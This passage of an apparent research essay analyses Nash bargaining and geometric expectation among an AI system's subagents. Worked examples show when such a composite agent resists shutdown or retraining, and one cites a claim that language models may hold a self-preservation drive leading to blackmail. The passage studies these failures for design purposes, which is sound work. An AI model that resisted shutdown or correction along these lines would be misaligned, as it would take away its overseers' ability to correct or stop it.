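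This matters for zero-outcome aversion because an agent can refuse to stake everything without treating ruin as infinitely bad. Tom assigns ruin a utility of zero, yet he never stakes everything on the 60 percent coin. Suppose both men are offered a single bet with a 99.9 percent chance of multiplying all their wealth by 100 and a 0.1 percent chance of losing it all. Tom accepts because his expected utility rises almost tenfold. Dick refuses, as he would for any prize and any positive chance of ruin, which violates the continuity axiom. The long-run argument is a good reason not to stake everything repeatedly, but it doesn't show that Tom should refuse this bet.

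### From a gambler's wealth to a member's gain

The algebra carries over from outcomes to members, but the long-run argument mostly doesn't, because it applies to wealth that multiplies over time. The Nash product multiplies different members' gains from a single choice, and nobody owns or reinvests the result.

Kelly stressed that the gambler must be able to reinvest. He wrote that if the gambler's wife allowed him one dollar a week to bet and didn't let him reinvest his winnings, the gambler should maximise his expected winnings and stake the whole dollar every week. He would then, with probability one, get ahead of anyone who divided the dollar differently. Losing everything on one bet isn't a disaster for this gambler, because he gets another dollar the next week.

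Some writers extend the argument from wealth to utility. *Should we maximize the geometric expectation* suggests that the arguments for Kelly betting also support maximising the geometric expectation of utility if utility has no upper limit. But the extended argument also requires utility to compound, so that someone with twice as much utility can gain twice as much from the next opportunity. That might be roughly true of a member that wants money or computing power and can use what it has to get more, though it's hard to see why it would be true of one that wants honest answers or a tidy room.

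Money also has a natural zero, unlike a member's utility. Someone with no dollars has no yen either, so changing the currency doesn't move the zero. With utility, a designer can choose the zero to get the behaviour they want. In a discussion of the post's version on the forum LessWrong, its author suggests that someone who wants a robot to avoid certain states at all costs could give those states zero utility and average geometrically. The robot's aversion would then come from the designer's choice, so it wouldn't be evidence that those states are infinitely bad.

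Even when the stakes are money, we have to decide what counts as the bettor's wealth. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave people 25 dollars and half an hour to bet on a coin with a 60 percent chance of heads. Many staked more than the Kelly amount, and some staked everything they had in the game. Viswanathan (2016), in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, responded to a draft of the study by showing that this can be rational for people with money outside the game. Someone with logarithmic utility and 100 dollars at home has 125 dollars in total, and the Kelly stake of 20 percent is 25 dollars. On a single flip, they should therefore stake their whole balance in the game, and losing it would not ruin them because they would still have the 100 dollars at home.

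### Ruin and shutdown

How closely shutting down an AI system resembles a gambler's ruin depends partly on whether the shutdown is permanent, since ruin ends all further play. Suppose a member wants staples, and the system makes ten a day with 60 days left to run. It would make 600 more staples if it kept running, 500 if it were paused for ten days, and none if it were shut down permanently. If the operators keep the system intact and later switch it back on, the member misses only some of the rounds. Deleting the system, or retraining it so that it no longer makes staples, would be more like ruin.

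Even then, permanent shutdown is closer to leaving a casino with one's winnings than to ruin. A ruined gambler loses everything they won in earlier rounds, but the staples the system has already made still exist, and someone else may go on making more. Shutdown ends the game after a fixed number of rounds, and Kelly said that in such a game the right stake depends on how the gambler values the possible results.

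Permanent shutdown does harm the member, because it loses whatever it would have gained later. But this loss is finite if the possible future gains are finite. An agent that maximises ordinary expected utility already counts this loss and may resist shutdown for that reason alone. A composite agent that multiplies its members' gains would have a further, much stronger reason to resist if its designer set the member's zero at "no more staples". This reason would come from the choice of zero, and would apply even if only one day of work remained.

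A gambler can also avoid ruin by keeping some money back, but an AI system can't eliminate its chance of permanent shutdown, because hardware fails and companies close. If permanent shutdown counted as zero and the system took a geometric expectation over outcomes as well as members, every option would score zero, and the system would have no basis for choosing between a safe course and a reckless one.

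## The objection that no outcome is infinitely bad, and the proposed repairs

An agent that takes a geometric expectation over outcomes treats an outcome with zero utility as infinitely bad, since no prize can make up for even the smallest chance of one. Critics object that nothing is that bad. People drive to the beach even though the trip slightly raises their chance of dying, and hardly anyone thinks they should stay home for that reason.

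### How a zero breaks the continuity axiom

The continuity axiom makes the objection precise. It is one of the conditions from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility theory. Suppose an agent prefers $M$ to $N$ and $N$ to $L$. The axiom requires some probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between $N$ and a lottery with a chance $p$ of $L$ and otherwise $M$:

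$$pL + (1-p)M \sim N$$

So a large enough risk of $L$ can spoil the chance of getting $M$, but a small enough risk can't.

Let $L$, $N$ and $M$ be outcomes worth 0, 1 and 100. A lottery gives $L$ with probability $p$ and $M$ otherwise. Its ordinary expectation is $100(1-p)$, which equals 1 when $p$ is 0.99. The agent is then indifferent between $N$ and the lottery, so the axiom holds. The lottery's geometric expectation is $0^p \times 100^{1-p}$. This is 100 when $p$ is zero, but 0 for any larger $p$ because the first factor is then zero. It never equals 1, so no probability satisfies the axiom.

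Only an exact zero has this effect. If the worst outcome is worth 0.01, the geometric expectation equals 1 when $p$ is one half. Even if it is worth $10^{-100}$, the agent will accept an almost 2 percent chance of it to get a chance at the 100.

One consequence is that the agent will give up a nearly certain gain to avoid a tiny chance of getting nothing. Suppose it holds a ticket that pays a million, except for a one-in-a-billion chance that it pays nothing. The ticket has a geometric expectation of zero, so the agent will swap it for a guaranteed payment of 0.01. The swap leaves the agent almost a million worse off unless the ticket would have paid nothing. Because the agent comes out ahead in that one case, this isn't quite a money pump, the standard argument against irrational preferences, in which a series of trades leaves the agent with a certain loss.

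The other consequence is that when every option has some chance of zero, the agent is indifferent between them, because they all have a geometric expectation of zero. It treats a lottery with a one-in-a-billion chance of zero the same as one with a 99.9 percent chance. If two lotteries have equal chances of zero, but one otherwise yields 1 and the other 100, the agent is still indifferent, although the second is never worse and usually better. If no real event has a probability of exactly zero, ties like these will arise in every decision. In practice the agent would be recklessly indifferent, and it would be extremely cautious only in the rare case where one option was perfectly safe.

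### Is expected value just as extreme?

Defenders of the geometric expectation can reply that ordinary expected value has a matching fault, because an expected-value maximiser will accept an almost certain loss for a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. If an agent has 100 and can pay 1 for a one-in-a-million chance of a prize, it will accept if the prize exceeds 999,999. An agent that maximises the geometric expectation would require a prize with more than 4,000 digits. On this view, expected-value maximisers are fanatical about very good outcomes and geometric maximisers about very bad ones, and neither is clearly more reasonable.

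We can refuse to gamble the whole world without treating its end as infinitely bad. Suppose there is a 51 percent chance of creating a second inhabited Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying this one. If two Earths are worth twice as much as one, the gamble has an expected value of 1.02 Earths, so an expected-value maximiser takes it. A geometric maximiser refuses, as most people probably would, which seems to favour the geometric side. But if value rose with the square root of the number of Earths, an expected-value maximiser would also refuse unless the chance of success was above about 71 percent. The geometric maximiser would refuse even at 99.9999 percent.

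The two faults also aren't really symmetrical. An expected-value maximiser turns down any given prize if the chance of winning is small enough, so the prize must grow without limit for it to keep accepting as the chance shrinks. A zero outcome outweighs everything else at any probability, without having to get worse. The true counterpart of a zero would be an infinitely good outcome, which expected utility theory excludes. The geometric maximiser is also vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, because it will accept the gamble for a large enough prize as long as it doesn't have to stake everything.

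An upper limit on utility protects an expected-value maximiser from the mugging, and a lower limit above zero does the same for a geometric maximiser. Economists have argued at length about such a lower limit when discussing climate change.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much people today should sacrifice to protect a future about two centuries away. He counts climate damage as lost consumption and sets present consumption at 1. In his main numerical example, the utility of consumption $C$ is $-1/C$ plus a constant. Samuelson gave the same utility function to Harriet, his most cautious investor. Like the logarithm, it falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, but much faster. At one percent of present consumption, the logarithm is about −4.6 and $-1/C$ is −100.

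Weitzman's "dismal theorem" concerns the value today of a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption. The unit is worth more if the future turns out poor, so its value today is an average over possible futures. Let $Y$ be the logarithm of future consumption. If $Y$ has a normal distribution whose width we know, very low values are so improbable that the average is finite. But we have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations. Allowing for errors in that estimate turns the normal distribution into a Student's t-distribution, which has "fat tails", meaning that the probability of extreme values falls much more slowly as they get more extreme.

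Meanwhile, the value of an extra unit rises exponentially as $Y$ falls. Suppose that the probability falls with the tenth power of the distance from the centre. Between $Y = -20$ and $Y = -21$, the probability drops by about 39 percent, while the extra unit becomes 7.4 times as valuable. Once $Y$ is low enough, each further step towards ruin adds more to the average value than the step before, so the average is infinite.

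Weitzman gets a finite answer, and avoids concluding that we should spend everything on the climate, by putting a floor under consumption, below which civilisation counts as dead. He links the floor to how much consumption a society would give up to make its own destruction less likely. If survival is worth 1,000 times present consumption, the floor is about 0.1 percent of present consumption. Eliminating a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe is then worth 83 percent of all consumption. The table repeats this calculation with other floors and with a logarithmic utility function.

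| Floor, as a share of present consumption | Worth paying, if utility is $-1/C$ | Worth paying, if utility is $\ln C$ |
|---|---|---|
| about 1% | 33% | 2.3% |
| about 0.1% | 83% | 3.4% |
| about 0.01% | 98% | 4.5% |

With Weitzman's function, the answer depends mainly on the floor, which we know very little about. Weitzman concluded from this that governments should be more cautious about greenhouse gas emissions, though the theorem doesn't determine how much more. The theorem also puts the burden of proof on economists who leave extreme outcomes out of their cost-benefit analyses.

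### Nordhaus's reply

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, the economist William Nordhaus (2010) objects to utility functions that assign minus infinity to zero consumption. A society with such a function would pay 10 trillion dollars to deflect a killer asteroid however unlikely the asteroid was, even at a probability of $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention would be ruinously expensive. Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

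Nordhaus also argues that fat tails alone don't produce an infinite loss. The tails must be very fat or the aversion to risk very strong, and the distribution of past collapses in consumption doesn't seem to have fat enough tails.

Weitzman answers an earlier version of this argument in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agrees that nobody would pay an infinite amount to eliminate the risk. But he argues that replacing the infinity with a large finite number doesn't solve the problem, because its size depends on obscure choices about how to cut off the tail. He adds that Nordhaus's own climate models use a utility function from the same family, so their results depend on such choices too.

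Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed the dispute and found that only the objection to the utility function succeeds. Some critics had pointed out that an infinite value for the first unit of consumption sent to the future doesn't mean we should send everything. Millner agrees, but only if we can transfer consumption with certainty. If spending on the climate only changes the odds, the theorem can apply to the whole decision. Other utility functions avoid the infinity, but we must then decide how bad a catastrophe would be, which Millner considers an ethical question as well as an empirical one.

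However, Millner shows that social welfare can fall without limit even if every individual's utility has a lower bound, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the total even when they make up a vanishing share of the population. This can't happen with a fixed weighted sum of finitely many bounded utilities, so the result matters more for very large and varied groups than for an agent with a few members.

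Nordhaus's objection applies fully to a composite agent that gives shutdown a value of exactly zero and takes a geometric expectation over outcomes. Like the society facing the asteroid, it would give up anything to avoid the slightest chance of shutdown. Values near zero are less of a problem, because the logarithm falls much more slowly than Weitzman's function as its input approaches zero. Nordhaus describes an earlier example by the economist John Geweke, similar to Weitzman's, in which expected utility is infinite for every function in the family except the logarithm. A simpler example is a payoff that is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. It can be arbitrarily close to zero, but its geometric expectation is about 0.37. With a utility of $-1/C$, its expected utility would be minus infinity.

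### Minimising the chance of a zero

One repair keeps exact zeros but breaks the ties between them. We replace every zero with a small positive number $\varepsilon$, compare the lotteries, and see which one wins as $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero. Suppose lottery A has a chance $a$ of zero and lottery B has a chance $b$. Let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the products of their other outcomes, each raised to its probability. The ratio of the two geometric expectations is

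$$\frac{\varepsilon^{a} R_A}{\varepsilon^{b} R_B} = \varepsilon^{a-b}\,\frac{R_A}{R_B}$$

If the chances of zero are equal, $\varepsilon$ cancels and the choice depends on the other outcomes. If A has the smaller chance of zero, the exponent on $\varepsilon$ is negative, so the ratio grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and A wins whatever the other outcomes are. In the limit, the rule therefore chooses the lottery with the smallest chance of zero and uses the other outcomes only to break ties.

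The cancelling is the sensible part, because a risk that every option carries equally shouldn't affect the choice. Nordhaus likewise argues that if no policy could stop the very worst asteroid strikes, they would be irrelevant to the choice of policy.

But the rule gives absolute priority to avoiding zeros. Suppose option A has a 0.1 percent chance of zero and otherwise yields 1, while option B has a 0.1001 percent chance of zero and otherwise yields a million. The chances of zero differ by one in a million, yet the rule selects A, and would still do so if B otherwise yielded a trillion.

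If a zero counted as a small fixed $\varepsilon$ such as $10^{-100}$, B would win by a factor of nearly a million. For A to win, $\varepsilon$ would need almost six million zeros after the decimal point. So the rule ranks A above B because it takes $\varepsilon$ all the way to zero, and hardly anyone who thought a zero was extremely bad, but not infinitely bad, would agree with that ranking.

The repaired agent may behave worse than the original. The original gives up everything for safety only if some option is completely safe, which real options rarely are, but the repaired agent does so whenever one option is even slightly safer than another. An AI system that counted permanent shutdown as zero would abandon all its other work if doing so reduced the chance of shutdown from 3 percent to 2.9999 percent. Its choices would also depend on differences in probability too small for anyone to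 estimate.

We can apply the same method to the gains of an agent's members. With equal weights, it ranks option C from the worked example, with gains of (100, 0), above no agreement, with gains of (0, 0), because C has fewer zeros. This removes the odd tie between them, but the method still ranks C below an option that gives each member a thousandth of a unit.

The method also brings back the problem of comparing units. Between gains of (100, 0) and (0, 50), it selects the first. If we measure the second member's utility in units a tenth as large, the second option becomes (0, 500) and wins. We could prevent this by giving each member its own $\varepsilon$ and rescaling it along with the utility, but the ratio between the $\varepsilon$ values would then be an exchange rate between the members, and Nash's product was attractive because it didn't require one.

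### Helping the worst-off member first

Another repair comes from research on fair division. *Fair and Efficient Division among Families* (Bade and Segal-Halevi, 2018) studies how to divide goods among families whose members share whatever the family gets but have different tastes. A husband might prefer his own family's bundle while his wife prefers the one that went to his sister's family. The family resembles a composite agent, and it can settle internal conflicts by Nash bargaining, with the "fair share", an equal portion of all the goods, as the disagreement point.

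Multiplying gains doesn't give such a family a complete ranking, because all bundles that leave some member with no gain tie at zero. Bade and Segal-Halevi therefore use the product only if both bundles give every member a positive gain. Otherwise, the family uses a lexicographic rule, which compares the worst-off member under each bundle, then the second worst-off if those two are equally badly off, and so on.

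The lexicographic rule ranks the options from the worked example in a sensible order. B, with gains of (4, 4), beats A, with (9, 1), because every member gains under both options and B has the larger product. A beats C, whose worst-off member gains nothing. C beats no agreement because the worst-off members tie at zero and the better-off member gains 100 instead of 0. D, with gains of (−5, −4), comes last because the rule never multiplies losses. It ranks no agreement above every option that leaves a member below the disagreement point, so each member keeps its veto.

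With three members, the lexicographic rule and the limit rule can disagree, as they do when the options are gains of (0, 1, 100) and (0, 2, 2). The limit rule treats the zeros as equal and multiplies the remaining gains, so it selects the first option, whose product is 100 rather than 4. The lexicographic rule selects the second option because the second worst-off member gains 2 instead of 1.

The lexicographic rule also has to compare members' units once a zero appears. Its ranking can depend on whether one member's gain of 1 is smaller than another's gain of 2, and rescaling a utility function can change the answer. Zero-outcome aversion also remains in full, since an option that gives everyone a thousandth of a unit still beats C. The repair is useful for ranking zero outcomes against each other, but it doesn't answer critics who think some zero outcomes are better than some options that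 help everyone a little.

### Excluding exact zeros

A model can also avoid the problem by making exact zeros impossible. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, members give higher probabilities to outcomes they favour, but every member gives every outcome a probability above zero. This fits language models, whose usual final step gives some probability to every possible next word or word fragment.

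Logarithmic pooling, which combines the members by multiplying their probabilities, still gives a lot of power to a member that strongly opposes an outcome. Suppose the only outcomes are shutting down and carrying on. One member gives shutdown a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.000001. With equal weights, we multiply the square roots of the members' probabilities for each outcome:

$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.000001} \approx 0.00071, \qquad \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.999999} \approx 0.70711$$

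Dividing the first number by the sum of both gives a pooled shutdown probability of about 0.1 percent. Linear pooling, which takes the ordinary average, gives 25 percent. The table shows what happens as the second member's probability changes and the first member's stays at 0.5.

| Second member's probability of shutdown | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.1% | 25.5% |
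| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99% | 25.0% |
| 1 in a million | 0.10% | 25.0% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0001% | 25.0% |

Under linear pooling, the second member can't push the group's probability of shutdown below 25 percent, however strongly it objects. Under logarithmic pooling, making its own probability a hundred times smaller makes the group's about ten times smaller, so it can get as close to a veto as it likes without reaching one.

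Weights also matter, which they don't when a probability is exactly zero. If the second member has a weight of only 0.1, its one-in-a-million probability reduces the group's probability of shutdown to 20 percent instead of 0.1 percent. This seems to me the most convincing of the three repairs, because a member's influence depends on both its weight and the strength of its opposition. The drawback, which Weitzman would recognise, is that the group's behaviour depends on whether someone decides that strong opposition means one in a million or one in a trillion.

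Pooling may still be a bad deal for the members, if we again measure their welfare by the logarithm of the probability they gave each outcome. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* proves that with two outcomes and two members who disagree, no choice of positive weights can make one member better off without making the other worse off. If a member gives shutdown a probability $x$ and the group gives it $p$, the member's expected welfare changes by

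$$(p - x)\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The logarithm is positive if $x$ is above one half and negative if it is below, so a member benefits when the group moves further in the direction that member already leans. The pooled probability lies between the two members' probabilities. Pooling therefore raises the probability for the lower member, who avoids a loss only by starting at one half or above. It reduces the probability for the higher member, who avoids a loss only by starting at one half or below. Both conditions can't hold when the members' probabilities differ, so at least one member loses. In the example, the member at 0.5 is indifferent and the member at 0.000001 loses.

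A third outcome can let both members gain. Suppose the system can also pause. One member gives about 40 percent to shutting down, 60 percent to pausing and one in a million to carrying on. The other swaps the figures for shutting down and carrying on. Equal-weight logarithmic pooling gives pausing 99.8 percent, because each member gives almost no probability to the extreme the other prefers. Each member's expected welfare rises from −0.67 to −0.53. Linear pooling gives each extreme 20 percent, and each member's expected welfare falls to −3.25. With any number of outcomes, linear pooling can never benefit one member without harming another, because averaging makes the group less certain than its members are on average.

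A third outcome doesn't guarantee a benefit, however, and the paper proves that for some groups no positive weights make everyone better off. Equal weights fail even when the two members' opposition is milder. If each gives 30 percent to its preferred extreme, 60 percent to pausing and 10 percent to the other extreme, the pool gives each extreme 18 percent, and each member's expected welfare falls from −0.90 to −0.97.

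## When shutdown is a zero outcome: three cases

Changing a composite agent's disagreement point can change whether it accepts or resists shutdown, even if its members' preferences stay the same. A member gains from shutdown if its utility from shutdown is higher than its utility at the disagreement point, and gains nothing if the two are equal. If its utility from shutdown is lower, the member is worse off than with no agreement, so it vetoes shutdown.

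### One example, three disagreement points

Suppose an AI system is halfway through translating a book when its operators ask it to shut down. The system has two equally weighted members, A and B. A mostly wants what the operators want, and B wants the book translated. A gets 20 from shutdown and 2 from resisting it. B gets 1 from shutdown, because half the book is done, and 2 from resisting, because the system then finishes the job. The result of each choice is certain, and the system cannot randomize between them.

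In all three cases, A's utility at the disagreement point is 0. B's utility at that point depends on what would happen to the translation if the members failed to agree. If the draft would disappear, B's utility is 0. If it would survive half-finished, B's utility is 1, and if another translator would take it to the three-quarter mark, B's utility is 1.5.

| Disagreement point | Gains from shutdown | Gains from resisting | Product for shutdown | Product for resisting | Choice |
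|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (20, 1) | (2, 2) | 20 | 4 | shut down |
| (0, 1) | (20, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 | 2 | resist |
| (0, 1.5) | (20, −0.5) | (2, 0.5) | none (B's veto) | 1 | resist |

If the draft would disappear, the composite shuts down, because shutdown multiplies A's gain by ten and only halves B's. B would need about 77 percent of the weight to prevent the shutdown.

If the draft would survive half-finished, shutdown leaves B exactly as well off as no agreement, so it is a zero outcome. The composite resists shutdown, and would do so even if A got 20 million from it or B had only a thousandth of the weight. But B has no reason to use its veto, so a rule that only checked for vetoes would allow shutdown. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* describes an AI system with such a rule. Its two subagents can each veto an action in favour of a default, and an action only has to be at least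 as good as the default for both.

If another translator would continue the work, B vetoes shutdown. The composite makes the same choice as before, but the difference would show if resisting became impossible. With B's disagreement utility at 1, shutdown and no agreement both score zero, so the composite might still shut down. At 1.5, it would have to accept no agreement. If B's disagreement utility were above 2, B would also veto resisting. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* describes the same difficulty, in which a member that is content with the default will veto everything else.

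The plain sum of the gains is 17 higher for shutdown than for resisting at every disagreement point. As Garrabrant notes, moving the zero points shifts the total for every option by the same amount, so someone who maximises the sum doesn't need to know them. But the sum does depend on units. If we measured B's utility in units a twentieth as large, resisting would have the higher sum, 42 to 40.

B wants a translated book and cares about staying switched on only as a way of getting one. Other members might care about staying on for its own sake. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* suggests that a language model may contain a tendency towards self-preservation, which could lead to blackmail when someone threatens to shut it down. If shutdown is the worst thing that can happen to such a member, its disagreement utility can't be lower than its utility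 from shutdown. Shutdown is then either a zero outcome or one that the member vetoes. The member could gain from shutdown only if failing to agree led to something it considers even worse, such as deletion.

### Just below the zero

The composite doesn't wait until B's gain from shutdown reaches zero before it starts to resist. If B's disagreement utility is $d$, the product is $20(1-d)$ for shutdown and $2(2-d)$ for resisting. Resisting has the larger product once $d$ exceeds 8/9, or about 0.89. Between 0.89 and 1, B still gains something from shutdown, and a larger benefit to A could still change the choice. The composite shuts down if A's gain from shutdown is more than

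$$\frac{2(2-d)}{1-d}$$

| B's disagreement utility | Gain A needs from shutdown |
|---|---|
| 0 | more than 4 |
| 0.5 | more than 6 |
| 0.9 | more than 22 |
| 0.99 | more than 202 |
| 0.999 | more than 2,002 |
| 1 | no gain is enough |

So if we see a composite agent resist shutdown once, we can't tell whether one subagent's gain from shutdown is zero or both gains are positive but A's is too small. To find out, we would have to keep making shutdown better for A and see whether the composite ever accepts it.

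Proportions make it easier to see why the required gain rises so fast. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) points out that when each agent's payoffs have arbitrary units, it is meaningful to say that a change doubles a payoff, but not that it adds some amount. The product compares options by these factors. When B's disagreement utility is 0, moving from resisting to shutdown multiplies A's gain by 10 and B's by 1/2, so the product becomes five times as large. At 0.9, A's gain is still multiplied by 10, but B's falls from 1.1 to 0.1, a factor of 1/11, so the product shrinks slightly. At 1, B's factor is zero, so the product is zero however much A gains.

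B loses the same half of a book each time. That loss looks small next to a gain of 2 but wipes out a gain of 1, and only the disagreement point determines which gain we compare it with. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* assumes that all gains are above zero, so a factor of zero never arises there.

*Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem* examines a design in which disobeying the shutdown button, rather than shutting down, makes the product zero. The system then shuts down even if the member that wants to work gets 1 from carrying on and only 0.001 from shutting down. But the post has to assume that this member gets more than zero from shutdown. If it gets exactly zero, the product is zero whether or not the system obeys, so nothing guarantees obedience.

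### Adding a constant to every gain

Fair division has a similar problem when someone receives nothing, so some researchers add a constant to everyone's utility before multiplying. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (2018) calls the result smooth Nash welfare. Kell and Sun (2021), in *Approximations for Allocating Indivisible Items with Concave-Additive Valuations*, describe adding the constant as giving each person all or part of a copy of their favourite item before the division begins.

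For a composite agent, this is the same as lowering the disagreement point. If we add $c$ to a gain of $u - d$, we get $u - (d - c)$, which is the gain from a disagreement point $c$ units lower. When the draft would survive half-finished, the products become

$$\text{shutdown: } (20+c)(0+c) = 20c + c^2$$

$$\text{resisting: } (2+c)(1+c) = 2 + 3c + c^2$$

Shutdown has the larger product when $17c > 2$, so the composite switches from resisting to shutting down once $c$ exceeds 2/17, or about 0.12. When $c$ is 0.1, the product is 2.31 for resisting and 2.01 for shutdown, so the composite resists. When $c$ is 0.15, the products are 2.47 and 3.02, so it shuts down.

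The constant makes the size of A's gain matter again. If A gained 20 million from shutdown, a constant just over one ten-millionth would be enough for shutdown to be chosen. But whoever picks the constant also decides how much A must gain before B can end up with nothing. A must gain more than 203 if the constant is 0.01, and more than 5 if it is 1.

It's easy to add a constant without meaning to. In the survey about health proposals, Moore and colleagues describe the disagreement point as a benefit of one, but they multiply the benefits without subtracting it, which amounts to adding 1 to every gain. As a result, a proposal that saves three groups 1, 101 and 101 dollars beats one that saves each group 20 dollars. If we subtracted the 1, the first proposal would score zero and lose.

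Adding a constant, like replacing zeros with a small number, makes the choice depend on the units of utility. With a constant of 1, shutting down scores 21 and resisting scores 6, so the translation system shuts down. If we measure B's utility in units a tenth as large, resisting scores 33 and shutting down still scores 21, so the system resists.

Kell and Sun deal with this by first rescaling everyone's utilities so that each person's favourite item is worth 1. Suppose we likewise rescale A and B so that the most each can gain is 1. Shutdown then has gains of (1, 0) and resisting has gains of (0.1, 1). With the constant added, the products are

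$$\text{shutdown: } (1+c)\,c \qquad \text{resisting: } (0.1+c)(1+c)$$

Both contain the factor $1+c$, and the other factor is always larger for resisting. So the composite resists whatever the constant is, and would still resist if A originally gained 20 million from shutdown. Even the plain sum is now larger for resisting, by 1.1 to 1. The constant leads to shutdown only if we let A's gain of 20 count for more than B's gain of 1.

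No single constant suits every problem, either. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* gets good results for some kinds of allocation by choosing the constant to suit the problem. But it also shows that when the options must fit within a budget or similar limit, no fixed constant guarantees an outcome close to the core, a standard of fairness that protects groups as well as individuals.

A designer who adds a constant to the gains has to decide whether the system checks for vetoes before or after adding it. When another translator would continue the work, B's gain from shutdown is −0.5. If the system checks before adding the constant, B keeps its veto. If it checks afterward, any constant above 0.5 removes B's veto, and one above about 0.65 makes the system shut down.

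This suggests using separate reference points for vetoes and for measuring gains, instead of one disagreement point for both. Suppose B may veto anything that leaves it with less than half a book, but we measure its gains from having no book. Shutdown passes the veto, since it leaves B with exactly half a book, and then wins by 20 to 4. B keeps the protection it would have had with a disagreement utility of 1, and shutdown is no longer a zero outcome. However, the designer now has to justify two reference points instead of one.

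### When nobody gains from shutdown

Much of the resistance to shutdown that looks like zero-outcome aversion has a simpler explanation, which is that both subagents prefer to carry on. Suppose the operators haven't asked for anything and the system is due to switch off at midnight. A no longer cares about shutdown and gets 0 from it, so shutdown is worth (0, 1), while carrying on is still worth (2, 2). With a disagreement point of (0, 1), shutdown gives gains of (0, 0) and a product of 0, and carrying on gives gains of (2, 1) and a product of 2.

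These are the same two products as when A gained 20 from shutdown and B gained nothing. But now both members prefer to carry on, so the choice doesn't depend on multiplying the gains. Any rule that selects the option all members prefer would give the same result. Adding the gains gives 3 for carrying on and 0 for shutdown, and counting only the worst-off member's gain gives 1 and 0.

Agents without subagents can also resist shutdown. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents that satisfy some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown button being pressed, even when this means giving up something else they value. Resistance to shutdown is therefore poor evidence that an agent multiplies subagents' utilities.

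The product of the members' gains makes a distinctive difference only if some members gain from shutdown while another gets nothing, and some other option benefits everyone. Shutdown often won't fit this description, because it stops the system's work on all its goals at once and so may well leave every member about where it would be without an agreement.

Failing to agree may even mean shutting down. The disagreement point in the translation example is then (20, 1), the members' utilities from shutdown. A would lose 18 if the system resisted, so A vetoes resistance and the system shuts down. The sum of the gains also favours shutdown here. If B gained 20 million from resisting, the sum would favour resistance, but A would still veto it. When shutdown is the disagreement point, a composite that respects vetoes can therefore be less inclined to resist than one that adds up gains, because any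 single member that would lose from resisting can prevent it.

Other rules besides the product also have an absolute aversion to zeros. Moore and colleagues describe a family of rules, which they credit to Moulin, with a setting $\alpha$ for how strongly the rule penalizes inequality. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the sum, 1 gives the product, and infinity gives the rule that considers the worst-off member first. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the rule raises each gain to the power $1-\alpha$ and adds the results. We can apply these rules to the gains of (20, 0) from shutdown and (2, 1) from resisting.

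At a setting of 1/2, the rule adds square roots and favours shutdown, by 4.47 to 2.41. At 3/4 it favours resisting, by 2.19 to 2.11, but would favour shutdown if A's gain rose from 20 to 25. A large enough gain for A leads to shutdown at any setting below 1, but no gain is large enough at 1 or above. So someone who objects to how the product treats a zero should also object to the worst-off rule. Someone who only wants a composite agent to dislike inequality can choose a setting below 1, though the result will depend on units.

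A designer who wants the system to accept shutdown needs to know which explanation applies. If one member's zero outweighs everyone else's gains, lowering the disagreement point or no longer multiplying the members' utilities may be enough. If every member prefers to keep running, neither change will help, and at least one member needs a different goal.

### Retraining that removes one goal

Retraining is more likely than shutdown to benefit some members and leave another with nothing, because developers often retrain a system to remove one tendency and keep the rest. Suppose an AI assistant has three equally weighted members. One wants accurate answers, one wants quick answers and one wants praise from users, which makes the assistant flatter people. Its developers plan to remove the wish for praise. Retraining would give the members utilities of (10, 10, 0), and avoiding it would give them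 (3, 3, 3).

If all three members have 0 at the disagreement point, the product of their gains is 0 with retraining and 27 without it. The assistant therefore resists retraining, although it would more than triple the gains of two members and raise the total gain from 9 to 20.

As with shutdown, the result changes with the disagreement point. Suppose the developers would release a different assistant without an agreement, one that users dislike, and this is worth −1 to the member that wants praise. That member's gain from retraining is then 1, and retraining wins by 100 to 36. If the present assistant stayed in service instead and earned praise worth 2, this member would veto the retraining.

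But removing a member's goal from the system doesn't automatically reduce the member's utility to zero. That utility depends on how much praise the assistant gets, and people may well praise an accurate assistant that doesn't flatter them. With the disagreement point at (0, 0, 0), retraining has the larger product if the praise is worth more than 0.27, which is 9 percent of what the member would get by avoiding retraining.

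*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* makes a similar point about an AI system that builds a successor. One member would presumably veto a successor that pursued only the other member's goal, because the vetoing member would expect to do worse than under the default. If that member expected to do no worse, the system could build the successor. The product rule is stricter because a member that does no better than the default still reduces the score to zero.

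The aversion to zeros also protects members only weakly against gradual change. Suppose an assistant has 100 members besides the one that wants praise, all with equal weights. A round of retraining that halves this member's gain increases the product if it raises everyone else's gain by 0.7 percent. After ten such rounds, the member has less than a thousandth of its original gain, and the others have each gained a little over 7 percent. The assistant would accept every round, but it would refuse a final one that reduced the member's gain to zero, even if that round doubled the gains of all the others.

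## Which disagreement point a composite agent should have, and who can move it

When two people bargain, they usually know what will happen if they fail to agree. For example, a buyer leaves the shop, or siblings go to court. The members of a composite agent share one machine and may have no alternative outside it, so someone has to decide what happens if they fail to agree.

### The candidates

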